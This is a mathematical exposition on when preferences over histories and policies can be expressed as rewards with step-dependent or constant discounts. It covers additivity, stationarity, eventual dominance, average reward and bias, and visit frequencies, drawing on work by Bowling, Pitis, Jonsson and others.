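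It fails because the multipliers differ. Take any two steps $t$ and $t'$, and let $A$ and $B$ be lotteries that can follow either of them. Under the rule $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)u(h)$, swapping the continuations changes the total utility by

$$\bigl[u(t\cdot A)+u(t'\cdot B)\bigr]-\bigl[u(t\cdot B)+u(t'\cdot A)\bigr]=\bigl(\gamma(t)-\gamma(t')\bigr)\bigl(u(A)-u(B)\bigr).$$

If both multipliers in the example were 0.5, the utilities would be 3 for WW, 1.5 for PP, 2.5 for WP and 2 for PW, and both totals would be 4.5. If someone's preferences are already known to fit rewards and multipliers, a single tie shows that two steps have the same multiplier, as long as $A$ and $B$ don't themselves tie. With forty kinds of step, 39 such ties would establish a constant discount.

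Without that prior knowledge, additive independence still guarantees a sum of some kind. Choose a reference item for each of two periods, $x_0$ and $y_0$, and set $u(x_0,y_0)=0$. The condition requires

$$\tfrac12(x,y)+\tfrac12(x_0,y_0)\sim\tfrac12(x,y_0)+\tfrac12(x_0,y),$$

so $u(x,y)=u(x,y_0)+u(x_0,y)$. The first term depends only on $x$ and the second only on $y$. For longer histories, the same argument separates one period at a time. However, the utilities for different periods may have nothing to do with each other. Someone who wants coffee in the first period and sleep in the second can pass the test, although no latest-step reward fits them unless the step also records the time.

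### A condition that makes every multiplier 1

To tell a plain sum from a constant discount, we need to compare histories of different lengths. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh do this with a condition they call additivity. Let $g$ and $h$ be two histories that lead to the same state, and let $A$ and $B$ be lotteries that can follow them. For any lotteries $C$ and $D$ and any probability $p$, additivity requires

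$$p(g\cdot A)+(1-p)C\preceq p(h'\cdot B)+(1-p)D\ \text{ with } h'=g$$

to hold exactly when it holds with $h$ in place of $g$ on both sides. In words, replacing one beginning with another in both lotteries must not change which lottery is better.

Memorylessness is the special case in which $h$ is empty and $C=D$, since independence then lets us drop $C$ and $D$. Additivity is stronger because $C$ and $D$ may differ, and their difference can offset the difference between $A$ and $B$. Adding the new beginning therefore has to preserve how much better one continuation is than another, as well as which is better.

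The W/P preference is memoryless but not additive. The person prefers an even mix of W and P, worth 1.5, to an even mix of P and PP, worth 1.4. Putting a W in front of the first history in each mix turns them into WW and P, worth 2, and WP and PP, worth 2.15. The preference reverses because the added W halves the advantage of W over P from 1 to 0.5, while the advantage of PP over P is still 0.8.

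The proof that every multiplier must be 1 starts from a tie that nobody could dispute. An even mix of a history $h$ and the empty history $\varepsilon$ is the same lottery whichever we list first:

$$\tfrac12h+\tfrac12\varepsilon\sim\tfrac12\varepsilon+\tfrac12h.$$

By additivity, we can put a step $t$ in front of the first item on each side, which gives

$$\tfrac12(t\cdot h)+\tfrac12\varepsilon\sim\tfrac12t+\tfrac12h.$$

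Since additivity implies memorylessness, the preference has rewards $r(t)$ and multipliers $m(t)$. The tie means $r(t)+m(t)u(h)=r(t)+u(h)$, so $m(t)=1$ whenever $u(h)\neq0$. If everything that can follow $t$ ties with the empty history, the multiplier makes no difference and we can set it to 1. Conversely, in a plain sum, a new beginning adds the same amount to both sides of any comparison, so additivity holds.

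Bowling and colleagues state that, given the four conditions, additivity is equivalent to temporal gamma-indifference with every multiplier equal to 1. Their proof that additivity implies this indifference establishes only memorylessness, which allows other multipliers. The argument above supplies the missing step.

Additivity is hard to ask a person about. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention an alternative from Richard Meyer's 1976 work. It combines memorylessness with the swap test, but allows the beginnings to have different lengths. If one beginning is empty, the swap detects a constant discount. For example, with both multipliers at 0.5, an even mix of PW and the empty history is worth 1, but an even mix of P and W is worth 1.5. Under a plain sum, both would be worth 1.5.

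They also suggest asking whether improving one part of a history ever makes the whole worse, which can't happen under additivity. It can happen under a constant discount because the improvement may delay what follows. With both multipliers at 0.5, PP is better than P, but PPWW is worth 2.25 and PWW is worth 2.5 because the extra pause postpones the work. Failing this check rules out additivity, but passing it doesn't prove additivity.

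### When some steps cannot follow others

The argument for additive independence used the combinations $(x,y_0)$ and $(x_0,y)$, so both must be possible. In many environments they aren't, because an agent's last step limits what it can do next. The classical theorems assume a product set, in which every item from one period can occur with every item from the others. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh say they needed a stronger condition than those theorems because this assumption can fail.

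Suppose a worker does one job in the morning and one in the afternoon. Morning job $a$ leaves time for $x$ or $y$, job $b$ for $y$ or $z$, and job $c$ for $z$ or $x$. Any two morning jobs have only one afternoon job in common, so we can never swap different afternoon jobs between them. Every preference passes the coin-toss test by default. But suppose the day $ax$ has a utility of 1 and the other five possible days have 0. If utility were a sum, we would have

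$$u(ax)+u(by)+u(cz)=u(ay)+u(bz)+u(cx),$$

because each job appears once on each side. The left side is 1 and the right side is 0, so no sum fits.

A lottery with three equally likely days would expose this, and additive independence in its general form covers such lotteries. But it would still give us only a separate utility for each period. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh instead rank trajectories of every length and from every starting state. Their proof uses only $h$, $t$, $t\cdot h$ and the empty trajectory, all of which exist whenever $h$ can follow $t$.

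Once a person accepts additivity, their preferences over runs from one starting state determine the rest, so they don't need to compare runs that start in unusual places. The utility of a trajectory $\tau$ that begins elsewhere is $u(\sigma\cdot\tau)-u(\sigma)$, where $\sigma$ is any trajectory from the usual start to the state where $\tau$ begins. This works whenever the agent can reach that state from the usual start.

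### When only the end state matters

In some tasks, the route to a state has no value of its own. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as examples, and contrast them with gymnastics and diving, where judges score how the athlete performs. For tasks of the first kind they propose path-obliviousness:

$$pA+(1-p)C\preceq pB+(1-p)D\iff pA'+(1-p)C\preceq pB'+(1-p)D.$$

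Here $A$ and $B$ start in the same state. $A'$ and $B'$ also share a starting state, which may differ from that of $A$ and $B$. $A'$ must lead to each final state with the same probability as $A$, and $B'$ with the same probability as $B$. Additivity is the special case in which only the beginnings change.

Two routes with the same start and end must therefore tie. Let $A$ and $B'$ be one route, let $B$ and $A'$ be the other, and let $C=D$. By independence, we can remove $C$ and $D$ from the condition, which then implies that the second route is at least as good as the first if and only if the first is at least as good as the second. By completeness, at least one of these holds, so both do.

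If the agent can reach every state from some state $s_0$, a preference satisfies the four conditions and path-obliviousness exactly when there is a function $\phi$ on states such that

$$u(\tau)=\phi(s')-\phi(s)$$

is a utility for it, where the trajectory $\tau$ runs from $s$ to $s'$. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call $\phi$ a potential function. To construct it, choose any value for $\phi(s_0)$ and add the utility of some route from $s_0$ to each state. Different routes give the same answer because they tie.

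In chess, suppose the potential is 0.5 for the opening position, 0.9 for a position where White has captured Black's queen, and 1 for a win. White earns 0.4 for reaching the second position and 0.1 for going on to win, a total of 0.5. A win by any other route earns the same total. Someone who prefers quick wins doesn't satisfy the condition unless the state includes the number of moves played.

The effect of path-obliviousness therefore depends heavily on what counts as the state. The W/P example has only one state, so every history starts and ends in it, and path-obliviousness would make all histories tie. But if the state included the running total of rewards, any plain sum would become a difference in potential. The history-based reward $u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$ from earlier also has this form, with the whole history as the state and the utility as the potential.

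### Stationarity and a constant discount

According to Pitis, the economist Tjalling Koopmans was the first to derive discounted utility from conditions on preferences, in 1960. Koopmans considered streams of consumption over time, without chance events. Under his stationarity condition, if two streams have the same first period, deleting that period and moving everything else one period earlier doesn't change which stream is better. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh compare this condition to memorylessness.

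A constant discount requires additive independence as well as stationarity. The W/P person's preferences are stationary, since deleting a shared first step never reverses them, yet W and P have different multipliers. Additive independence rules this out by preventing the first step from affecting the weight of the later ones.

If the ranking includes lotteries, additive independence and stationarity together imply a constant discount factor. By additive independence, a stream has utility $u_1(x_1)+u_2(x_2)+u_3(x_3)+\cdots$, assuming the sum is finite. By stationarity, $u_2(x_2)+u_3(x_3)+\cdots$ must rank the later parts of streams in the same way as $u_1(x_2)+u_2(x_3)+\cdots$. Two utilities for the same preference differ only by a positive factor and a constant. If the factor is $\gamma$, each period's utility function is $\gamma$ times the previous period's, plus a constant that doesn't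 affect any comparison, so period $n$ has weight $\gamma^{n-1}$.

People often violate these conditions. The impatient person in the earlier example, who would wait an extra day for \$10 more in the distant future but not today, violates stationarity. Pitis cites a 2002 review by Shane Frederick, George Loewenstein and Ted O'Donoghue, which concluded that the discounted utility model "has little empirical support" as an account of human behaviour. He replies that people are often irrational, so this evidence doesn't show that discounting is a bad standard. That reply is reasonable for lapses of patience but weaker for violations of additive independence, such as a taste for variety, which isn't a mistake but can't be expressed as a sum of separate period utilities.

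A person may also appear to discount because they expect that the run might end. If it continues with probability 0.9 after each step, the chance of receiving a reward ten steps later is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that a plain sum can reproduce a constant discount $\gamma$ in this way if the designer changes the chance of ending after a step from $e$ to $1-\gamma(1-e)$. So before adding a discount, it makes sense to ask whether the person would still care less about later steps if those steps were certain to happen.

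### A preference that no constant discount fits

Pitis asks whether rationality requires a constant discount, and answers no. Of his seven conditions on preferences over prospects, four are the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, written in terms of strict preference. The other three are:

- Irrelevance of unrealizable actions: two policies tie if they produce exactly the same process from the starting state.
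- Dynamic consistency, as described earlier: taking an action doesn't change how the agent ranks plans, although learning how a chance event turned out may.
- Horizon continuity: if the agent follows one policy for $n$ steps and then switches to another, the utility approaches that of never switching as $n$ grows.

He also assumes that the ranking of prospects doesn't depend on the time or on earlier events. Every MDP with a constant discount below 1 satisfies all seven conditions, but so do some preferences that no constant discount can express.

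In Pitis's example, an agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The table compares the utilities he assigns to several plans with their values under a constant discount of 0.9, using rewards chosen to match the utilities of the first five plans.

| Plan | Utility | Value with a constant discount of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
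| Stay on the low path | 100 | 100 |
| From the middle path, jump down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Take one step on the middle path, then jump | 70 | 70 |
| From the high path, jump down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| Take one step on the high path, then jump twice | 60 | 60 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 | −20 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 | −30 |

The last two plans come out in the wrong order, and changing the discount doesn't help. With a discount of $\gamma$, the reward for a step on the middle path must be $70-80\gamma$, and for a step on the high path $60-70\gamma$. Staying on a path for ever is worth its reward divided by $1-\gamma$, so the middle path always comes out ahead by

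$$\frac{(70-80\gamma)-(60-70\gamma)}{1-\gamma}=10.$$

Rescaling the utilities doesn't help either, because it can't reverse the order of the two plans.

Multipliers that depend on the step solve the problem. Pitis gives a step on the high path a reward of 25 and a multiplier of 0.5, and a step on the middle path a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 0.875. Delaying the jump by one step then moves the value halfway from 70 to 50 on the high path, but only an eighth of the way from 80 to 0 on the middle path. With a constant discount, both values would have to move by the same fraction.

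The example shows that someone can reject a constant discount without violating any of Pitis's conditions. He chose the numbers himself, so it doesn't establish that such preferences are common.

A multiplier can even be above 1. Suppose the agent trips half of the time when it tries to stay on the high path, and slides down to the middle. If the multiplier for trying is 1.2, then trying until it trips, and jumping to the low path afterwards, has a utility $U$ with

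$$U=25+1.2\left(\tfrac12U+\tfrac12\times80\right),$$

which gives $U=182.5$. The value of never tripping would be infinite, but the chance of never tripping is zero. The earlier argument for keeping multipliers at or below 1 required bounded utility even for repetitions that can't happen. Pitis objects that a chess program has no reason to evaluate an endless repetition of the same opening move.

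Horizon continuity can rule out a decision problem even when its best policy has a finite value. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) gives an example with one state and two actions. The safe action has a reward of 10 and a multiplier of 0.5, and the risky one has a reward of −25 and a multiplier of 2. Always playing safe is best, with a value of 20. But taking the risky action $n$ times before switching permanently to the safe one is worth $25-5\times2^n$, which falls without limit as $n$ grows. Horizon continuity rules out this example because it applies to every policy, including those a sensible agent would avoid.

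### What a constant discount can still get right

Even when a constant discount can't express the whole preference, it can make the right policy optimal. For any preference that satisfies Pitis's conditions and has an optimal policy, and for any constant discount $\gamma$ from 0 up to but not including 1, he defines the reward

$$R(s,a)=U^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U^*(s')].$$

Here $U^*(s,a)$ is the utility of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then behaving optimally, and $U^*(s')$ is the utility of behaving optimally from the next state. Adding the discounted value of the next state to this reward gives $U^*(s,a)$, so the resulting "optimizing MDP" assigns the correct value to the optimal policy and to any single action followed by optimal behaviour. Pitis proves that no other reward does this for the same discount.

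The second column of values in the table comes from the optimizing MDP for a discount of 0.9. These values match the utilities for jumping at once and for waiting one step. But waiting two steps on the high path before jumping has a utility of 55, while its value in the optimizing MDP is 51. The errors grow with further delay, until staying on the high path wrongly gets a lower value than staying on the middle one.

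Pitis derives a formula for the error. For a policy that stays in one state for ever, taking an action with the true multiplier $\Gamma$, it reduces to

$$U^*-U=\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\Gamma}\,(V^*-V),$$

where $V^*$ and $V$ are the values of the optimal policy and this policy in the optimizing MDP. Staying on the high path and staying on the middle path both fall 100 short of the best plan from the same start. The true losses are 20 and 80, because the multipliers are 0.5 and 0.875. An agent that hasn't found the best policy could therefore improve its discounted reward while making things worse for the person.

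Like the recipe of +1 and −1, the construction requires the designer to know the right behaviour beforehand. With $\gamma=0$, the reward is $U^*(s,a)$. Since $U^*$ depends on what the environment allows, adding a ladder to the cliff could make the rewards wrong. The optimizing MDP is more useful for explaining behaviour, because an observer can always account for an optimal policy by some reward with a constant discount, even if the preference behind the policy has no such reward.

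Pitis suggests two ways to keep more of the preference. The designer can give the agent the multipliers along with the rewards, or have it choose among broad goals first and then use a separate MDP for each goal. Small errors in the multipliers matter when the multipliers are close to 1. For example, raising a constant discount from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of an endless steady reward by 11%. The right multiplier also depends on how long a step lasts, so a designer who halves the length of each step has to change the multipliers.

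## Tasks without a fixed end

A person's preferences over finite histories cover only runs that end, but an agent that patrols a building or balances a power grid may never stop. We can still cut the run off after $n$ steps. Each policy then gives a lottery $D_n$ over histories of $n$ steps, and the person can compare two policies' lotteries for $n=1$, $n=2$ and so on. But the preferred policy may change with $n$, so ranking the policies requires a rule that turns infinitely many comparisons into one.

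### Eventual dominance

Bowling and colleagues count policy $\pi_1$ as at least as good as $\pi_2$ if and only if there is some $N$ for which

$$D_n^{\pi_2}\preceq D_n^{\pi_1}\quad\text{for all } n\ge N.$$

This means that $\pi_1$ must be at least as good from some step onwards, whatever happened earlier. If rewards and multipliers express the preference over finite histories, this eventual dominance amounts to comparing $V_n$, the expected discounted sum of the first $n$ rewards. For undiscounted sums, it is the overtaking criterion, which *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) attributes to a 1965 work by the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker.

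Suppose one policy receives a reward of 1 at every step, while another receives −10 for training at the first step and 2 at every later step. After $n$ steps their total rewards are $n$ and $2n-12$. The second policy's total is lower for the first eleven steps, equal at the twelfth and higher from then on, so the second policy eventually dominates.

In an episodic task, such as a single game, $V_n$ stops changing once every run has ended, so the comparison stops changing too. If the multiplier at the end of a game is 0, only the first game counts. A designer who cares about an endless series of games therefore needs a nonzero multiplier at the end of each one.

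With a constant discount, the difference between two policies' sums approaches a limit. If the limit isn't 0, its sign decides the ranking, as in ordinary discounted reinforcement learning. If the limit is 0, the ranking depends on the partial sums. With a discount of 1/2, the rewards 1, 0, 0, … and 0, 1, 1, 1, … both have an infinite sum of 1, but the second sum is below 1 after any finite number of steps, so the first policy is strictly better under eventual dominance. The rewards 1, −3, 3, −3, 3, … have an infinite sum of 0, but their partial sums alternate in sign (1, −1/2, 1/4, −1/8, …), so eventual dominance can't rank them against rewards that are always 0.

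### Average reward and bias

Without discounting, totals often grow for ever, and designers compare long-run averages instead. The average reward of a policy is $\mu=\lim_{n\to\infty}V_n/n$, if this limit exists. Bowling and colleagues prove that if $\mu_A>\mu_B$, then $V_n^A>V_n^B$ from some step on. To see why, let $m$ be the number halfway between the two averages. From some step on, $V_n^A/n$ stays above $m$ and $V_n^B/n$ stays below it. Multiplying by $n$ gives

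$$V_n^A>nm>V_n^B.$$

Two policies can have the same average $\mu$ although one of them starts better. The bias measures this head start:

$$b=\lim_{n\to\infty}(V_n-n\mu).$$

An agent that earns 1 at every step has a bias of 0. One that earns nothing for three steps and 1 from then on has the same average but a bias of −3. Bowling and colleagues' second proposition is that if the averages are equal and $b_A>b_B$, then $V_n^A>V_n^B$ from some step on. The proof is almost the same. If $m$ is now halfway between the two biases, then from some step on

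$$V_n^A-n\mu>m>V_n^B-n\mu,$$

and adding $n\mu$ to each part gives the result. (The printed version has a stray factor of $1/n$ in its last lines, which the argument doesn't need.)

Eventual dominance therefore agrees with average reward whenever the averages differ, but it doesn't reproduce the preference of someone who cares only about the average. That person is indifferent to the three lost steps and would be indifferent to a million. According to Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, the standard criticism of average reward is that it ignores improvements in any finite number of periods.

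### Policies that eventual dominance leaves unranked

Suppose an agent chooses once between two endless sequences of rewards, and the person's preference over finite histories is a plain sum:

$$+1,\,-1,\,+1,\,-1,\dots\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.5,\,0,\,0,\,0,\dots$$

The first sequence has a total of 1 after an odd number of steps and 0 after an even number, while the second always has a total of 0.5. The lead therefore changes at every step, and neither sequence eventually dominates. The propositions don't rank the two sequences either, because both averages are 0 and the first sequence has no bias, since its total never settles.

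The person's preference over finite histories is complete, since they can rank the two sequences after any given number of steps, but they have no ranking of the two policies. So when runs are endless, a preference that is complete over finite histories can leave some policies unranked, and a finite set of policies may not contain one at least as good as all the others.

This can happen in very simple environments. In Jonsson's variation on a 1968 example by Eric Denardo and Bruce Miller, an agent starts in one state, moves to one of two others, and then alternates between those two forever, whatever it does. One first action gives the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other gives $c$, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. The first running total minus the second is $2-c$ after an odd number of steps and $-c$ after an even number, so for any $c$ between 0 and 2, neither action eventually dominates.

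One response is to weaken the definition of "optimal" to include any policy that no other policy strictly beats. Jonsson notes that economists studying growth have often done this. In his example, this definition makes both actions optimal for every $c$ between 0 and 2, although most people would presumably want the action with $c=1.99$ rather than the one with $c=0.01$.

### Letting the discount tend to 1

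Another response is to discount both sequences by the same $\gamma$, subtract, and let $\gamma$ rise towards 1. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, define what it means for a reward to express a preference over endless runs in this way. Lottery $A$ is at least as good as lottery $B$ if and only if

$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\bigl(v_\gamma(A)-v_\gamma(B)\bigr)\ge0,$$

where $v_\gamma$ is the expected discounted sum. For a policy with average reward $\mu$ and bias $b$, this sum is $\mu/(1-\gamma)+b$ plus an error that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If two averages differ, the first term outweighs everything else. If they are equal, the biases decide.

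The alternating sequence has a discounted sum of $1-\gamma+\gamma^2-\dots=1/(1+\gamma)$, so its advantage over the other sequence is

$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma}-\frac12.$$

This tends to 0, and the two policies tie. If the run ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, $1/(1+\gamma)$ is also the probability that it ends after an odd number of steps, which gives a total of 1. As the expected length of the run grows, odd and even endings become equally likely, and the expected total approaches 0.5.

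The tie doesn't depend on discounting. Let $s$ be the sequence 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, …, and delay it by one step, with a reward of 0 in the gap. If the delay were an improvement, a second delay would be one too, provided that putting the same reward in front of two sequences never changes their order. But two delays replace 0.5 and −0.5 at the start with 0 and 0, which leaves the sum unchanged, so together they aren't an improvement. By the same argument, a delay can't make things worse. So if the person can compare $s$ with its delayed copy, the two must tie. Adding $s$ to both gives +1, −1, +1, … and 0.5, 0, 0, …, which also tie if adding the same rewards to two sequences never changes their ranking.

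Jonsson and Voorneveld generalise the idea in their compensation principle, under which delaying a sequence by one step loses nothing if its average reward fills the gap. In the three-state example, the second action delays the sequence 2, 0, 2, 0, … and puts $c$ in the gap. The sequence's average is 1, so delaying is better exactly when $c$ is above 1.

For plain sums, a policy that is at least as good as another under eventual dominance is also at least as good under the limit, although a strict preference may become a tie. The table compares the rules on five pairs of reward sequences. Only the last column uses discounting.

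| First sequence | Second sequence | Average reward | Eventual dominance | Discount tending to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … | First is better | First is better | First is better |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, … | Tie | First is better | First is better |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | 0, 1/2, 1/4, … | Tie | First is better | Tie |
| 1, −1, 1, −1, … | 0.5, 0, 0, … | Tie | Unranked | Tie |
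| 1 at step 1, −1 at step 10, 1 at step 100, …, otherwise 0 | 0.5, 0, 0, … | Tie | Unranked | Unranked |

In the last row, the total stays at 1 or 0 for longer and longer stretches. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the discounted sum keeps swinging from below 0.3 to above 0.7, so it has no limit. Marklund and Van Roy consider only lotteries in which each state has a well-defined long-run frequency, but this restriction doesn't exclude the example, because the agent could spend nearly all its time in a single resting state.

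A policy that depends only on the current state can't produce such a sequence in an environment with finitely many states. Its expected rewards follow a repeating pattern plus a remainder that shrinks to zero. Jonsson shows that the limit ranks every pair of these policies, and that one of them is always optimal. He also shows that any complete ranking of these policies that satisfies a few further conditions, including the two used in the argument about delays, must agree with the limit.

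Jonsson cites a proof that no explicit rule can rank every pair of endless sequences of 0s and 1s if raising a reward always counts as an improvement and swapping two rewards never matters. A constant discount below 1 does rank every pair, but swapping two rewards can then change a sequence's value.

A discount close to 1 can replace the limit only if it is close enough, and how close it must be depends on the environment. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, some policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for every discount close enough to 1. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes on long but finite horizons* (2019) explains that such a policy is called Blackwell optimal and also has the highest average reward. With $c=1.01$ in the three-state example, the second action is better in the limit, but the first is better at any discount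 below about 0.9802, so a designer who chose 0.98 instead of 0.99 would get the wrong action.

### Learning about endless runs from short ones

Nobody can inspect two endless runs and say which is better. Marklund and Van Roy therefore ask people to choose between partial trajectories, and assume that people judge each one by how they imagine it will continue. Someone comparing two clips of a chess game may prefer the one in which White captures the queen, because they expect White to go on to win. In earlier sections, by contrast, a finite history was an outcome in itself.

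In their model, the score of a partial trajectory is the sum of its rewards plus a value $V$ for its last state. They prove that if $r$ and $V$ fit the person's choices between partial trajectories, then $r$ expresses the person's preference over endless runs. This holds even if the person is wrong about what will happen next, because the mistaken belief affects only $V$. They assume that some reward expresses the preference over endless runs, and that the imagined future has the same long-run state frequencies wherever it starts.

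The designer can learn less about the rewards from preferences over endless runs than from preferences over finite histories. Adding 5 to every reward changed the earlier comparison between a single pause and the empty history, but it can't change a comparison between two endless runs, since both gain 5 at every step. The designer therefore can't recover this constant from preferences over endless runs, and needs it only if the agent might be able to stop.

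### Continuity at infinity

Pitis's prospects already run forever, so he needs no rule for extending the preference to endless runs. He instead assumes horizon continuity, which requires the effect of switching to another policy to shrink to zero as the switch happens later. If the other policy is to stop and receive no further reward, the utility of an endless run is therefore the limit of the utilities of finite runs.

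Pitis uses the condition to prove that if an optimal plan exists, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. The proof starts with the rule that the optimal plan uses at its first step. By dynamic consistency, an agent that follows this rule for one extra step before starting the plan does no worse than if it had started the plan immediately. Repeating the argument shows the same for any finite number of extra steps. By horizon continuity, the agent also does no worse if it follows the rule forever.

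A task with an undiscounted sum of rewards shows why the last step needs an assumption. The agent can wait, which earns 0, or collect a reward of 1 and finish. Collecting after any finite number of steps is optimal, but waiting for ever earns nothing. Episodic tasks without discounting therefore satisfy horizon continuity only if no policy can postpone the end for ever, although Pitis states that they satisfy it without mentioning this restriction. With a constant discount below 1 and bounded rewards, horizon continuity always holds, because the rewards after step $n$ contribute less and less as $n$ grows.

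Horizon continuity excludes the alternating sequence instead of ranking it. Following that sequence for $n$ steps and then stopping has value 1 if $n$ is odd and 0 if $n$ is even, so the values don't converge as $n$ grows. The condition also excludes preferences that depend only on the average reward, since no finite number of steps before the switch affects the average.

Pitis compares his condition to countable transitivity, which Matthew Sobel proposed in 1975. (Bowling and colleagues mention both as alternatives to eventual dominance, but swap the names.) Ordinary transitivity covers only finite chains of comparisons, and the waiting example shows how an infinite chain of harmless delays can still result in a loss.

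### Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes

If we treat endless trajectories as outcomes, the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions no longer guarantee that expected utility ranks the lotteries. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that we can number the finite trajectories 1, 2, 3 and so on if the states and actions are countable. Endless trajectories are uncountable even with only W and P to choose from. If the agent chooses between W and P by tossing a fair coin at every step, each endless trajectory has probability 0. The earlier proof replaced a lottery's outcomes one at a time, but replacing any finite number of these trajectories leaves the lottery unchanged.

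A strange preference can therefore satisfy all four conditions. Any lottery divides into single trajectories with positive probability and a remainder in which each trajectory has probability 0. Suppose someone values each lottery by the total probability of its remainder. The value of a mixture is then the weighted average of the values of its parts, so the four conditions hold. But any trajectory that is sure to occur has value 0, while the endless coin-tossing has value 1, so this person prefers tossing the coin to every trajectory it could produce.

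Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh exclude such cases with Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle. A lottery $A$ that is certain to give an outcome at least as good as $B$ must itself be at least as good as $B$, and the same must hold with "at most" in place of "at least". The principle is needed when a single lottery can have infinitely many outcomes, although they introduce it for uncountable sets of outcomes. Pitis's set of prospects is also uncountable, but the four conditions are enough there because each lottery contains finitely many prospects. Conversely, a run that ends with probability 1/2 after each step gives a lottery over infinitely many finite histories, and replacing them one at a time never finishes.

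The expected utility must also be finite. Suppose a run ends after $n$ steps with probability $1/2^n$, and a history of $n$ steps has a utility of $2^n$. The expected utility is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Mixing this lottery with a bad outcome still gives an infinite expected utility whenever the lottery has positive probability, so no mixture is exactly as good as a middling outcome, and continuity fails. The same construction works for any utility without an upper limit, by choosing outcomes with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. A preference that covers all such lotteries and satisfies continuity must therefore have a bounded utility. A constant discount $\gamma$ below 1 ensures this if no reward exceeds some $R$ in absolute value, because every total lies between $-R/(1-\gamma)$ and $R/(1-\gamma)$.

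A plain sum has no such bounds, so the designer has to restrict the lotteries instead. Bowling and colleagues use lotteries with finitely many outcomes each. These are enough for eventual dominance, because a policy can produce only finitely many $n$-step histories when the sets of observations and actions are finite. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh define the utility of an endless trajectory as the limit, as $n$ grows, of the utility of its first $n$ steps, and the value of a policy as the expected value of this limit. They acknowledge that the limit may not exist, as with the alternating rewards, and that some policies then can't be compared.

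Even when all the limits exist, the two approaches can disagree. Suppose an agent repeatedly bets \$1 on a fair coin and stops as soon as it is \$1 ahead. It eventually wins \$1 with probability 1, so the policy is worth 1 if we take the limit of each run first. But every bet is fair, so the expected total after $n$ bets is 0 for every $n$, and the policy ties with never betting under eventual dominance. After 100 bets, the agent is \$1 ahead in about 92% of runs and on average about \$11.56 behind in the other 8%. The two approaches agree if the agent must also stop once it is \$1,000 behind. It then wins \$1 with probability 1000/1001 and loses \$1,000 otherwise, which is worth 0 under both approaches.

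## Preferences among policies in one known environment

A designer who knows the environment can state a goal more directly by ranking policies. The designer then needs to compare only what those policies produce in that environment, not every lottery over histories. How often each policy takes each action in each state determines whether a reward that depends only on the latest step, with a constant discount, can express the ranking.

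### Visit frequencies

Suppose the W/P agent can now see whether it is day or night. It starts during the day, and day and night alternate whatever it does. A policy that never randomises picks one action for the day and one for the night, so there are four such policies: WW, WP, PW and PP, with the daytime action first.

For a constant discount $\gamma$ below 1, the visit frequency of a state-action pair under a policy $\pi$ is

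$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,\;a_t=a).$$

This is the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, except that a visit at time $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$ of a visit. The value of the policy under a reward $R$ is then

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^tR(s_t,a_t)\right]=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a).$$

The second step only regroups the rewards in the sum by state-action pair instead of by time. With a discount of 1/2, the agent's daytime visits add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 and its night visits to 2/3.

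| Policy | W by day | P by day | W by night | P by night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WW | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| WP | 4/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| PW | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| PP | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

Policies with the same visit frequencies have the same expected cumulative reward, because that total is the sum of the rewards weighted by those frequencies. Suppose one agent tosses a coin at the start and then either always works or never works, while another tosses a new coin at every step. Both have frequencies of 2/3 for each daytime action and 1/3 for each night action, so no latest-step reward can rank one above the other, even though their runs look very different.

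The value used to rank policies must also be linear in their visit frequencies. If one policy's frequencies are the average of two others', its value is the average of theirs. Conversely, a ranking of all policies, including random ones, can be expressed as expected cumulative reward if policies with equal frequencies tie and the ranking satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, with mixtures of visit frequencies in place of mixtures of lotteries. The utility theorem then gives a linear function of the frequencies plus a constant. Since the frequencies always add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, we can include the constant in the rewards by adding $(1-\gamma)$ times the constant to each one.

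The same rewards can produce different rankings of policies under different discount factors. Suppose working earns 1 by day and 1.5 by night, and pausing earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, WP (work by day, pause by night) is worth 1.33 and PW (the reverse) is worth 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, WP is worth 5.26 and PW is worth 7.11. For this reason, Abel and Ho insist that rewards have a definite meaning only with a rule for adding them up.

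Because value is linear in the reward, adding two reward functions adds their values for every policy. However, averaging the best behaviours for each reward may not produce the best behaviour for their sum. In Abel and Ho's example, one goal is for a rat to reach a large cheese and a small blue one, and the other is for it to reach the same large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two best routes might send the rat straight to the large cheese without reaching either small one.

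### Three ways to state a task

Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of task in a known environment. The first is a set of acceptable policies, all of which must be better than every other policy. The second is a partial order on policies, which ranks some pairs of policies and leaves the rest unranked. The third is a partial order on trajectories of a fixed length, which can express a task such as getting safely to a goal in under thirty steps or settling for a subgoal in under twenty. The first two cover only deterministic policies and compare them by their value from the start state.

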